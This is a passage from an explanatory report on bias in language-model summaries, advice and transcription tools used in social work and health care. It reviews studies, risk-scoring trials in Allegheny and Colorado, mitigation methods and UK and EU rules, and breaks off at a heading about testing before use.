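For example, workers might use the phrase in 20% of files on group A and 10% of files on group B. If the model recommends the service in 80% of files without the phrase and 60% of files with it, 76% of group A and 78% of group B will get the recommendation. Swapping the group label would not reveal this two-point gap, which comes entirely from the workers' wording.

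The example also shows why a large wording effect can produce a small average gap. Most of the harm falls on people whose files contain the phrase, who are 20 percentage points less likely to get the service whichever group they belong to.

Small differences can build up in a long file. In the American hospital studies, stigmatising words appeared in a few per cent of notes at most. Suppose a phrase expressing doubt appeared in 1.3% of notes on one group and 1% on another, and each note was independent of the others. After 50 notes, about 48% of files on the first group and 40% on the second would contain at least one such phrase. Copying and pasting between notes would change these figures, and one phrase among 50 notes would presumably influence a model less than one in a short case. None of these experiments used a file that long.

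### From hospitals to social work

The wording effect could be stronger in social work. Huang and colleagues found the largest drop in treatment scores for fibromyalgia, which no laboratory test can confirm, and they suggest that the models had few objective facts to weigh against the doubt. A social worker's file has fewer such facts than most medical notes. No blood test shows whether a father is coping or whether a woman can wash without pain, so a model has to rely more on how somebody described them. This is an inference from one of four conditions, and the experiment would have to be repeated with case records to confirm it.

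The label effects are harder to transfer to child protection, because a higher urgency rating has different consequences there. An emergency patient rated as more urgent sees a doctor sooner, but a family may get an investigation. The slightly higher urgency ratings that Omar and colleagues found for Black patients might therefore help them in a hospital, while similar ratings might work against Black families in child protection.

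An unnecessary mental health assessment could also do more lasting damage in a child protection file. Suppose a model recommends one for a lesbian mother who has asked for help with childcare. Even if the assessment finds nothing wrong, the file will show that someone thought she needed it, and a later reader may count that as a concern.

In the nursing plans, the model was most likely to recommend family support for older, rural and less educated patients. The plans don't show whether these patients had relatives able to help. Recommending family support for an older patient is harmless if it is added to professional care, but in a council's support plan for an adult, it could replace paid help.

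Huijzer and Chen's study comes closest to decisions in social services, but the models they tested had to answer yes or no to short invented requests, mostly about business, finance or government. In practice, a social worker can ask a model for several options, request more information or reject its advice. The finding that labels mattered most in close decisions may still apply, since social workers are more likely to want a second opinion when a decision is close.

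### When groups should get different advice

Omar and colleagues acknowledge that depression is more common among LGBTQIA+ and homeless people, so some difference in mental health recommendations could reflect real need rather than prejudice. They object to the size of the difference, and to recommendations that the doctors could not justify from the case. A higher average risk is a reason to ask a patient about their mood, but a poor reason to order a mental health assessment for someone who came in with back pain.

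Some labels also describe a person's circumstances. The models were more likely to recommend hospital admission for homeless patients, and Omar and colleagues count this as bias. But a patient with pneumonia who has nowhere to recover may need a hospital bed more than one who has a home and someone to look after them. Being homeless is no reason to think a scan would be more or less useful, though. Whether a difference is fair therefore depends on the recommendation as well as the group.

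Researchers can solve part of this problem by choosing their cases carefully. Zack and colleagues left out lower abdominal pain because its likely causes differ between women and men. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of Chinese models, used the same 19 cases and also relied on symptoms that had little or no connection to the patient's social background. If a model's advice still changes with the patient's background in such a case, the difference is hard to justify.

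Social work has fewer cases of this kind, because a person's circumstances are often the reason for the referral. A refugee mother may need an interpreter, and a gay teenager whose parents have thrown him out may be safer with a foster family that accepts him. In both examples, the worker can point to a fact about the person that makes the service useful, and a group average can't replace that fact.

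Differences that come from an earlier writer's wording are usually harder to justify. "He claims he can't manage the stairs" and "he can't manage the stairs" describe the same difficulty, and the word "claims" isn't evidence that he can. If the writer had reason to doubt him, such as seeing him climb the stairs easily, the file should include that observation, and a model would then be right to take it into account.

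## Do biased notes and summaries change what workers decide?

No published study appears to have followed a model-written note or summary through to a decision about a real family or service user. The claim that a slanted summary causes someone to miss out on care or be investigated is still an inference.

The evidence that biased notes and summaries change social workers' decisions is indirect. Trainee doctors chose weaker pain treatment after reading a note that cast doubt on the patient. Clinicians and members of the public followed a biased model's advice in fictional emergencies. Child protection workers in two American counties made different decisions about real families once they could see a computer's risk score, but that score is a number and doesn't come from a language model.

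### Doctors who read a loaded note

At a large American teaching hospital, 413 medical students and junior doctors each read one of two notes, assigned at random, about the same invented patient. Mr R is 28, has sickle cell disease and arrives at the emergency department in severe pain. In the neutral note, he still has pain of 10 out of 10 and isn't tolerating his oxygen mask. In the biased note, he insists that his pain is "still a 10" and refuses the mask. The researchers based the biased note on text from the hospital's records.

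Readers of the loaded note liked him less. They averaged 20.3 on an attitude scale from 7 to 35, compared with 25.1 for readers of the neutral note. The junior doctors also chose drugs and doses for his pain, and those who read the loaded note chose weaker treatment. Their choices averaged 4.7 on the researchers' scale of treatment strength, which ran from 2 to 7, compared with 5.3 for those who read the neutral note.

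That drop is modest, and the loaded note differed from the neutral one in about twenty places, far more than most real notes would. Some of the changes added unflattering details instead of changing the wording. The loaded note mentioned that Mr R's girlfriend had her shoes on the bed and asked for a bus token, while the neutral one said only that she was by his side. Huang and colleagues' experiment on language models has the same weakness.

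Many readers noticed the slant. When the researchers asked what the note's author thought of Mr R, 88% of those with the neutral note said the attitude was neutral or positive, but only 45% of those with the loaded note did. Many picked out the phrases responsible. The results don't show whether the people who noticed were less affected, but the loaded note still affected the group as a whole. Experience didn't help much either. Junior doctors had more negative attitudes than students whichever note they read, and the loaded note lowered both groups' scores by four or five points.

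A social worker who takes over a file is in much the same position as these doctors. If a model has summarised the file, a word such as "insists" could influence first the summary and then the person who reads it. Researchers have tested these two effects only separately.

### Instructions and flags

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested how often people reject prejudiced advice from a model. They showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. The researchers asked participants to send either medical help or the police, and to choose the police only if they thought the man might become violent. They randomly varied whether each man was Black or white and whether the summary mentioned that he was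 Muslim.

One group decided without help. The others got advice from GPT-2, either an unbiased version or one the researchers had biased by training it on just 2,000 short sentences. The advice was either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag marking the call for risk of violence.

Participants who received no advice treated Black and white men alike, and treated Muslim men the same as men whose religion went unmentioned. With biased instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.25), and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion went unmentioned. If clinicians called the police for 30 in every 100 white men, odds 1.54 times as high would mean calling them for about 40 in every 100 Black men. Non-experts showed similar gaps. With biased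 flags, neither gap was statistically significant among clinicians or non-experts.

The next table gives the odds of calling the police when the model's advice favored doing so, divided by the odds when it didn't. A value of 1 means the advice had no effect.

| Participants and model | Instruction | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 |
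| Non-experts, unbiased model | 2.87 | 1.18 |
| Non-experts, biased model | 3.82 | 0.99 |

Adam and colleagues think that instructions encourage people to accept the model's view without question, while flags leave them room to judge. An instruction gives participants an answer to the question they have to decide, so they must overrule it to disagree, whereas a flag is one consideration to weigh against the rest of the call. They also suggest that clinicians ignored the biased flags because the flags appeared implausibly often.

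The difference in how closely people followed flags and instructions is convincing. The difference in racial bias is less certain, because the confidence interval for clinicians who saw biased flags ran from 0.76 to 1.65, which includes the effect of instructions. The call summaries also stated each man's race, which may have made participants wary.

A case summary resembles a flag because it doesn't tell anyone what to do. But Adam's participants could always read a call description that the model had not written, while a manager who reads only a model's summary has nothing to compare it with. The encouraging result about flags therefore applies better to a warning displayed beside a record than to a summary that replaces the record.

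### Choosing candidates in four minutes

People followed a biased model even more closely in a hiring experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people recruited online to choose three of five male candidates to interview. Four candidates had equally good work histories. Two of them were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Anyone who chose three qualified candidates had to pick more from one group than the other. The researchers simulated the model's recommendations so that they could control the bias.

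Without advice, participants favoured white candidates for well-paid jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the model recommended only white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only candidates of other races. When the researchers gave the model a milder bias, copied from how real language models rank CVs, participants' choices closely matched the model's, with no significant difference.

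Participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still somewhat influenced by them. They were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the model recommended only non-white candidates. Experience of hiring and knowledge of AI in recruitment made no detectable difference. People who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status chose candidates who defied the stereotype about 13% more often, though no individual comparison was statistically significant.

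These participants lost nothing by following the advice, because the four main candidates were equally good and nobody really got an interview. They weren't professional recruiters, and they had only four minutes, a limit the researchers set to match the pace of real CV screening. The result is best read as a measure of how a recommendation affects choices between similar candidates. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were less likely to rely too heavily on AI when the task was easy. A social worker would presumably reject a model's suggestion to close the case of a child with unexplained burns, but might accept its view on which of two struggling families to visit first.

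### When the summary itself is slanted

Very few experiments test how summaries, rather than advice, affect decisions, and the closest one to this question is about shopping. Alessa, Somane and colleagues found in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that summaries by five families of language models changed the sentiment of the source text in 26.42% of cases. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, 70 people then read either original product reviews or a model's summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews.

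UC San Diego's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, describes this as customers being 32% more likely to buy. The gap is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 62% more likely. That gap overstates the effect of an ordinary summary. MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* reports that the researchers looked for extreme examples, such as summaries that turned clearly negative reviews into positive ones.

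The experiment shows that a summary can change a choice without recommending anything. It did not examine social groups, and a shopper reading about a headlamp has less reason than a social worker to check the original. But the summaries dropped complaints and kept praise, which is uncomfortably close to Gemma describing a woman with poor mobility as "independent".

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

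The most complete record of professionals using computer predictions about real families comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses structured data, such as a family's previous contact with child protection and other county services, and is not a language model. Like the tool that Field and colleagues studied, it scores each report from 1 to 20 by the risk that the county will remove a child from home.

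The tool came into use in August 2016. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report that meets its definition of abuse, so the score affects only the remaining reports, which mostly allege neglect. The call screener reads the allegation, looks up the family's history and then sees the score. If the score is very high, the system recommends an investigation by default, but a supervisor can override this.

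*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by the research group GroupLens, describes a study in which Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with those the tool would have produced alone and found that the workers narrowed the racial gap. The account opens with a screener considering a report that two parents were using cocaine and had left their one-year-old alone in a filthy house. Official records confirmed past drug problems. But a worker who visited found the house clean, the father employed, and the mother a year sober and at home full-time, although the father said he was using again. A score built from administrative data would reflect the old drug records but probably not the clean house.

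Critics are concerned by the tool's own recommendations. An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center cites a calculation that the tool, acting alone and selecting a similar share of calls, would have recommended investigating two-thirds of Black children and about half of all other children. Critics also object that the data come mostly from poor people, who use public services more, and they worry about the tool's use in places with less human oversight. "It's not decreasing the impact among Black families," said Logan Stapleton, one of the researchers who worked with Cheng.

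In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) instead compared the county's decisions before and after the tool arrived, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool. The three researchers call the comparison by Cheng and colleagues "purely theoretical" because the tool was not designed to run without people.

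Before the tool, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. The gap was 6 points among reports with the same risk score, which the researchers calculated afterwards for the earlier years. The tool's arrival cut the first gap by 3.3 points and the second by 3.1. Subtracting one from the other gives a rough idea of what changed:

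| Gap in investigation rates, in percentage points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 11 | 7.7 |
| Reports with the same score | 6 | 2.9 |
| Remainder, linked to different scores | 5 | 4.8 |

Nearly all the improvement came from workers treating families with the same score more alike. The part of the gap associated with Black families' higher scores hardly changed. The developers' and critics' claims are therefore more compatible than they sound. The developers have evidence that workers with the tool were more even-handed than workers without it. The critics mainly object to the scores themselves, and using those scores more consistently doesn't address that objection.

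Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that the gap in removals within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, or 48%. Both changes occurred mainly among high-scoring reports, where the default recommendation applies. Wrongly investigated and wrongly dismissed reports both became less common for Black and white children, though the researchers judged errors by later removals, which may themselves be biased. A before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes, but the removal result held up when the researchers used the automatically investigated abuse reports as a control group.

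*Using algorithms in child welfare* (Child Welfare Monitor, 2023) describes an earlier, less favourable evaluation, in which part of the initial gain in accuracy faded and there were no "large or consistent" differences in outcomes between racial groups. These findings disappointed the tool's supporters, but they also did not confirm the fear that it would make racial disparities worse.

A technical fault that showed some screeners the wrong scores for a time accidentally tested automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners generally moved their decisions closer to the scores after the tool arrived, but were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Screeners also did not override the tool more readily for one racial group in a way that would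 have added to existing disparities.

Those screeners could judge a wrong score against the allegation and the family's history, which they had in front of them. A bad summary is harder to catch because, if it leaves out the grandmother who collects the children every day, there is no odd-looking score to prompt the reader to check.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Eiermann points out in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* that much of the research on risk scores and official decisions covers a single area's criminal justice system, and that some of it uses hypothetical cases. A trial in a large Colorado county avoided both limits. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly assigned 4,681 reported children to have a score available or not when teams of about five workers met to decide which families to investigate. The tool resembled Allegheny's but had no default recommendation,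 and using it was voluntary. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

The score affected what happened to children, but not because workers followed it. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose teams had the score. That difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068), but the difference in a combined measure of hospital visits linked to maltreatment was significant (p = 0.046). Children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than before, and the total number of investigations didn't rise.

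The teams' meeting notes suggest an explanation. When workers had the score, they wrote more about things it left out, such as who was in the family and what had changed since the last report. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together the family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation.

Among children with below-average risk scores, Black children in the control group were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children. When teams could see the score, the rates were similar. These results are uncertain because only 170 Black children took part, and the smallest group in this comparison contained 23 of them.

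If a score can change what workers discuss, a paragraph of text probably can too. In Colorado, the change seems to have helped, because the score summarised information workers could already look up and they had been taught what it did and didn't measure. A slanted summary could just as effectively draw their attention to the wrong part of a family's life, but nobody has run a similar trial with slanted summaries.

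### Whether a visit puts it right

Social workers meet the people they assess, which is the best reason to doubt that biased summaries do much harm. A worker who reads that Mrs Ahmed "needs some help with bathing" may visit her, see that she can't lift her leg over the side of the bath, and write that down instead. The Allegheny screeners' handling of wrong scores shows that professionals notice when a computer's output doesn't fit what they know.

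The person who decides which families to visit often has only text to go on. The Colorado teams sent investigators to about 30% of reported families. Most of the others heard nothing, and many never learned that anyone had reported them. If a summary makes a child look safer than the full record would, probably no one will visit the home.

Visits are therefore better at correcting exaggeration than omission. An investigator who expects neglect may find a clean, well-fed baby, although the family will still have gone through an investigation. Gemma's summaries tended to play down women's needs more than men's, and that kind of mistake can keep an older woman from being visited at all.

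A visit may also come too late to change a first impression. Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information received and to discount what comes later. *Mitigating Anchoring Bias When Using AI in Social Work Research* warns social workers about this risk when they use AI. In medicine, *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* cites research in which professionals started from an AI diagnosis and would "work backward" to see whether other information fitted it. A social worker who has read "history of non-engagement" might do the same when a mother takes a long time to answer the door. None of this research measured how far a home visit reduces anchoring, so Rickman's doubt that a visit would completely undo the effect of a misleading summary is reasonable but untested.

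Time also matters. Wilson's participants had about a minute for each qualified candidate, and child protection teams often decide within minutes whether to investigate a family. The Colorado workers discussed each report as a group, but a duty manager reading summaries alone at the end of the day has no colleagues to disagree with and little time to open the files, which the summaries are meant to make unnecessary.

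The visit may not produce independent evidence if the worker uses an AI transcription tool to record it. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* reports an argument that similar tools in medicine select and reword what happens in a consultation, which shapes how later readers understand the patient. If the tool softens the assessment in the same way as the earlier summary, the next reader will find two documents that agree and may take the second as confirmation of the first.

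Professionals seem to resist a computer's mistakes best when they have their own information and time to use it. A worker who has known a family for two years and uses a summary to check a date is in little danger of being misled. The danger is much greater for a worker who has never met the family and uses the summary to decide whether anyone should. Workers may also be less suspicious of summaries than of risk scores because summaries look like paperwork. The Colorado county trained its workers not to decide on the score alone, but Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning that the risks of transcription tools "aren't being fully assessed or mitigated".

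### One point either side of a cut-off

In an invented example, a council has too few staff to assess everyone who asks for help at home. A manager reads each person's summary, scores the urgency of their case out of 20 and sends a social worker this month to anyone who scores 12 or more. The manager scores a woman one point lower if her summary says she "needs some help with washing" than if it says she "cannot wash alone".

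| | "Cannot wash alone" | "Needs some help with washing" | Social worker sent this month? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Dunn | 17 | 16 | Yes, with either wording |
| Mrs Iqbal | 12 | 11 | Only with the first wording |
| Mrs Reid | 6 | 5 | No, with either wording |

The softer wording lowers each woman's score by one point but changes the result only for Mrs Iqbal. England's eligibility rules can have a similar effect because they require an adult to be unable to achieve at least two of the listed outcomes. Playing down one difficulty could disqualify someone with exactly two, while someone with five would still meet that condition.

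Suppose 100 women apply and, with the blunter wording, 40 would score 12 or more, eight of them exactly 12. If the model softens every summary, 32 women get a visit instead of 40. If it softens one summary in five, regardless of need, the expected number falls only to 38.4. Real managers don't apply a cut-off so exactly, so more women would risk losing a visit, but each woman's risk would be smaller.

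An effect this concentrated is hard to detect. A trial would need about 560 women in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the larger difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, and nearly 15,000 in each group for the smaller one. A council that compared a few hundred decisions could easily find no difference, even if its software was delaying help for some women whose cases were borderline.

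## What reduces the bias, and who checks for it?

Developers can reduce a model's bias by changing its training text, its instructions or its internal workings. None of these methods is reliable alone, and a council that buys a finished product can use only some of them. Councils depend on social workers to check each draft. A worker who checks carefully can put back what the model left out, but one who sees one file at a time will rarely notice that the model treats groups differently.

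### Balancing the training text

A developer can copy every training document, swap the groups in the copy, such as mothers and fathers, and train the model on both versions. In the earlier example of 200 missed appointments, workers wrote "failed to engage" about 30 of 100 mothers and 10 of 100 fathers. Adding the swapped copies gives 200 notes on mothers and 200 on fathers, with the phrase in 40 of each. The best-fitting model then gives the phrase a probability of 20% whether the note is about a mother or a father.

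Swapping gender closes the gap but doesn't remove the phrase, and the model now uses it to describe fathers twice as often as the workers did. Swapping also produces some nonsense, such as a father recovering from a caesarean. Race is harder to swap than gender because names, dialect and family history in a file can reveal it.

This method requires the developer to prepare and train on twice as much text, and a council can't apply it to a model that somebody else has already trained. A supplier could use it when training a general model further on old case files, though associations from the general training might remain. Kondapally and colleagues tried a related method on dialect, with mixed results.

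### Removing names and group markers

A council can delete names, pronouns and ethnic labels before a model reads a record, then restore the names in the summary. This is cheap, but other details often still reveal the person's gender or ethnicity.

Suppose 20% of a council's clients belong to a minority group. One client's file contains no name or ethnic label, but it mentions a postcode, a place of worship and a community club, each three times as common in that group's files as in everyone else's. If the three details are otherwise unrelated, they multiply the odds that the client belongs to the group by 27, from 1:4 to 27:4, which is a probability of 87%.

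Deletion can be uneven, since the name-finding programs that Field and colleagues tested missed Black people's names more often. It can also remove facts that matter, such as a religious need that a care home must meet. And it leaves in words like "claims", which can lower the quality of advice about a person of any group.

### Instructions and post-training

Any council can easily tell a model to be neutral. In the experiments described earlier, instructions to avoid bias or to rewrite stigmatising notes worked only partly, and one instruction made GPT-4 overcorrect.

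Instructions may also work better in a test than in use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide which job applicants to interview. Simple anti-bias instructions worked when the prompt contained little detail. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company and a demand to accept only the best applicants, gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared between groups. The models favoured Black and female applicants, so testing only for bias against those groups would have missed the problem. A council's real prompts are also long and full of local detail, which is a reason to test the exact prompt staff will use.

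Post-training changes the model more deeply than an instruction does, but only a developer or a supplier with access to the model can do it. It has reduced open insults more than associations with dialect. Post-training can also differ between versions, so a council can't assume that an updated model behaves like the one it approved.

### Editing what happens inside the model

As a model reads, it turns each token into a long list of numbers called activations. A researcher can give it many pairs of texts that differ only in gender, average the activations for each gender, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, $v$, along which the model's activations differ by gender. The researcher can then cancel that difference while the model is running:

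$$h' = h-\big((h-\mu)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations, $h'$ is the edited one, $\mu$ is the average over both genders, and $v$ has a length of 1. If texts about women measure 3 along this direction and texts about men measure 1, both measure 2 after the edit. Everything else in the activations stays the same.

Karvonen and Marks used this kind of edit on race and gender in the hiring task. It reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting they tried, and usually to below 1. The models lost little ability. They recommend that developers stop relying on prompts alone.

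The edit would be harder to use in social care than in hiring. A hiring decision needs no pronouns, but a model that has lost information about gender may write a summary that calls Mrs Ahmed "he" or confuses a child's mother with the father. The edit also requires access to the model's internal numbers. A supplier has that access with an openly available model such as Llama, but not with a model available only through another company's servers. Each edit also removes only the group difference that somebody has thought to look for.

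Choosing a different model avoids this engineering. The contrast Rickman found between Gemma and Llama 3 shows how much the choice can matter. But Parker reports that councils lack detailed information on how the available tools compare for bias or accuracy.

### What social workers catch

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published *Scribe and prejudice?* in February 2026. Its researchers spoke to people in 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a legal advice organisation for people who need care. In CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, said the team carried out 39 interviews. Most were with social workers who used AI transcription tools, and the rest were with managers and outside experts.

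The social workers were mostly enthusiastic. Some halved the time they spent producing documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. At least one could work normal hours for the first time in years. Many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to type, and one used the time she saved to message children about their day at school.

Even the most enthusiastic users had seen errors. One draft described symptoms of suicidal thinking that nobody had mentioned in the conversation, and the worker removed it before it reached the council's system. Other drafts named the wrong people, or discussed the weather and the family's pets when the important subject was a child's distress at the parents' arguments. One social worker called her tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. Bruff attributes such wording to the models' training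 text.

These interviews show that errors occur, but not how often. People who volunteer to talk about a tool may like it more than their colleagues do, or have had more trouble with it. The study also didn't count errors by race, gender or disability, so it offers little direct evidence of bias between groups.

All the councils made social workers responsible for checking drafts, but they didn't agree on what a check involved. Some workers went through every line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors before pasting the draft into the file. Nobody admitted to letting errors through, but several people had seen such mistakes in colleagues' records.

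CELCIS also heard from Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway. The council requires staff to edit every note, and managers then check the notes again. Morgan compares the tool to "a Dictaphone and a typist". That comparison fits a word-for-word transcript, but when the tool lists actions or fills in a template, it can leave out parts of the conversation that a typist would keep. Workers checking these drafts have to look for what is missing as well as what is wrong.

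Suppose a model leaves an important fact out of 20% of women's summaries and 15% of men's. A worker who compares each summary with the full source and restores 90% of the missing facts cuts the gap from 5 percentage points to 0.5, even without knowing about the bias. A worker who skims and restores only 10% leaves a gap of 4.5 points.

Noticing the pattern is much harder than correcting it. Somebody would need to examine about 900 summaries for each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold. At ten a week, this would take one worker more than three years. Councils could see the pattern sooner by pooling drafts, but they would need to keep the drafts and the sources. Meers and colleagues describe the transcript these tools use as "temporary", and once a council deletes it, nobody can find out what the summary left out.

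Few councils check for bias. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that most evaluations focused on time saved, because councils had bought the tools to cope with staff shortages. Some councils had also studied quality and consulted people with experience of care, but others couldn't afford to. The institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer.

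A missed error mainly harms the family and the worker. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the institute's warning that staff could face "professional or legal repercussions". Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reports a later warning that social workers' use of the tools poses "significant risks" for family justice. Family courts rely on social workers' written evidence, and a judge may be unable to tell which sentences a model wrote. For this reason, Bruff wants records to make the use of AI easier to identify.

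### What carers think of the check

Meers and colleagues asked 1,102 carers in England to read about a social worker who visits someone called Alex to assess their needs. Each carer read one of three randomly assigned versions, in which the worker typed notes, used an AI summary after checking it, or used an AI summary without checking it against the recording. The scores below are the percentage who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

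| The process... | Typed notes | AI, checked | AI, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| was impartial, with no prejudice | 48.8 | 45.0 | 10.7 |
| gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6 | 42.9 | −14.2 |
| was transparent | 35.4 | 41.1 | −20.0 |
| treated Alex as an individual | 52.8 | 27.3 | −17.2 |
| respected Alex's privacy | 52.5 | 15.3 | −2.8 |
| gave Alex enough control | 18.1 | 5.6 | −43.7 |

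Carers rated the checked summary about as impartial as typed notes, but worse for privacy and for treating Alex as a person. Leaving out the check lowered nearly every score. In written comments, most carers accepted the tools if a worker checked the output and people could properly consent to the recording. The researchers call this group "cautious adopters". A minority, including many of the older participants, opposed any use of AI in social care.

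The carers came from an online panel and weren't a representative sample, though about half of them cared for someone who had been through a needs assessment. The researchers described a check in which the worker made sure the summary was accurate and corrected it where necessary, so carers may trust a two-minute skim less. The study shows that carers expect checking to remove prejudice, but it doesn't show that checking does so.

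Consent is difficult for some people even when the check is good. Social workers told the institute about children who disliked being recorded because of earlier police interviews. Other social workers said they wouldn't use the tools with people who had paranoia or schizophrenia. If these people opt out, their records will come from typed notes while other people's come from a model, so the quality of a record could depend on a person's disability or history.

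### What the law requires

Public bodies in Great Britain have a public sector equality duty under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010. In everything they do, they must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The law covers characteristics such as age, disability, race, religion, sex and sexual orientation. It doesn't cover income, even though poverty affects how workers judge families.

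The duty concerns how a council reaches a decision, so a council can breach it without anyone proving that its software is biased. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the duty by using facial recognition cameras without finding out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court held that the force still had to check, even though the manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. A council that relies on a supplier's assurance about a case-note summariser would be in a similar position, though a court might not accept the comparison.

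The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* tells public bodies to assess bias, reduce it and comply with the public sector equality duty. The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI*, a guide written with the equality and data protection regulators, explains how to assess the effect on equality before and throughout a purchase. The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* call for meaningful human review wherever AI could affect individuals.

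In September 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care published *Using AI in adult social care*, guidance for care providers that requires a member of staff to check the accuracy of any care plan written with AI. The department also acknowledges that there is little evidence that these tools can produce truly personal plans. An accuracy check would not catch a plan in which every sentence is true but the person's most serious needs are missing.

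In November 2026, the government published its first guidance on AI for both children's and adults' social care. The Department for Education's landing page, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), describes the guidance as non-statutory and aimed mainly at councils in England. The Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), lists governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight among the subjects covered, but does not mention bias. The equality duty still applies to councils.

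The government is still finding out how councils use these tools. In its March 2026 call for evidence, *AI and other digital technology in children's social care*, the Department for Education said it had "limited information" on AI in practice. For *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care*, Lacey (2026) gathered views from suppliers and councils that July and August, as part of government-funded work to inform future guidance. Such interviews can show what people worry about but can't measure a gap between groups.

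Other agencies have stricter rules. Some police forces have banned AI transcription in joint meetings with social workers and children because they doubt its accuracy, and some councils ban it from statutory work. In health care, the medicines regulator treats such tools as medical devices. A social worker at a hospital meeting may therefore be using a tool that the doctors there aren't allowed to use.

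The European Union's AI Act deals with bias before a product reaches a council. Systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential services are classed as high-risk, so their developers must examine the training data for bias and make human oversight possible. These requirements were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for an assessment, unless they profile people. Suppliers of note-taking tools could try to use that exemption, although what a summary leaves out can affect the assessment.

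In the United States, the National Association of Social Workers' code of ethics requires social workers to take reasonable steps to keep records accurate and forbids them to discriminate. These rules apply to a note no matter who or what drafted it. The association's joint standards on technology date from 2017, before tools like these existed. Professional standards also bind social workers more directly than they bind the companies that supply the tools.

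### The case for using the tools

Parker reports that 85 councils were using one AI transcription tool in 2025. The time savings could be large. In Dumfries and Galloway, children's social workers were working nine unpaid hours a week. A pilot there in a different team, which works with adults at risk of harm, saved staff up to nine hours a week on average.

The government's favourite example is Swindon, where a pilot in adult social care cut the time to write up an assessment from four hours to an hour and a half. This 62.5% cut matches the 63% reduction in administrative time that the Department of Health and Social Care reports, though Meers and colleagues attribute that figure to a trial in Sandwell. A National Audit Office case study, covered in Scottish Legal News' *England*, estimates that a related tool in the probation service could free up 450,000 hours of staff time a year.

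Swindon also cut the average assessment conversation from 90 minutes to 30. The government presents this as a benefit, but it means less time with the person as well as less paperwork. Morgan's staff estimated that note-taking took up 30% to 40% of some complex meetings. Cutting that much from 90 minutes would leave about an hour, so note-taking alone may not explain the fall to 30. Shorter conversations would be a concern if they produced fewer facts, because models rely more on learned associations when the source has little information.

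The tools can also make social work more equal for staff. The Swindon tool particularly helped workers with visual impairments and those whose first language isn't English, and the Ada Lovelace Institute heard of similar benefits for neurodivergent workers.

A good tool might write fairer records than people do. Parker suggests that its drafts could be as good as a stretched social worker's own notes, or better. A worker who types up three visits at nine in the evening has to reconstruct them from memory and may fill the gaps with assumptions. A transcript keeps the woman's own words about not being able to lift her leg over the side of the bath. That benefit is smaller for people the software mishears. Bruff mentions research in which such tools worked less well for people with some accents, speech impediments or English as a second language.

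It is still unclear whether these tools are fairer than the social workers they help. Rickman's study shows that Llama 3 can summarise even-handedly, but it did not compare the model's summaries with any written by social workers. Councils can also save time by using shorter forms. Research in Practice notes that social workers spend longer than necessary on recording because they record too much, and shortening a form doesn't carry the risk of adding false reports of suicidal thoughts, as using an AI tool does.

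### A test before use

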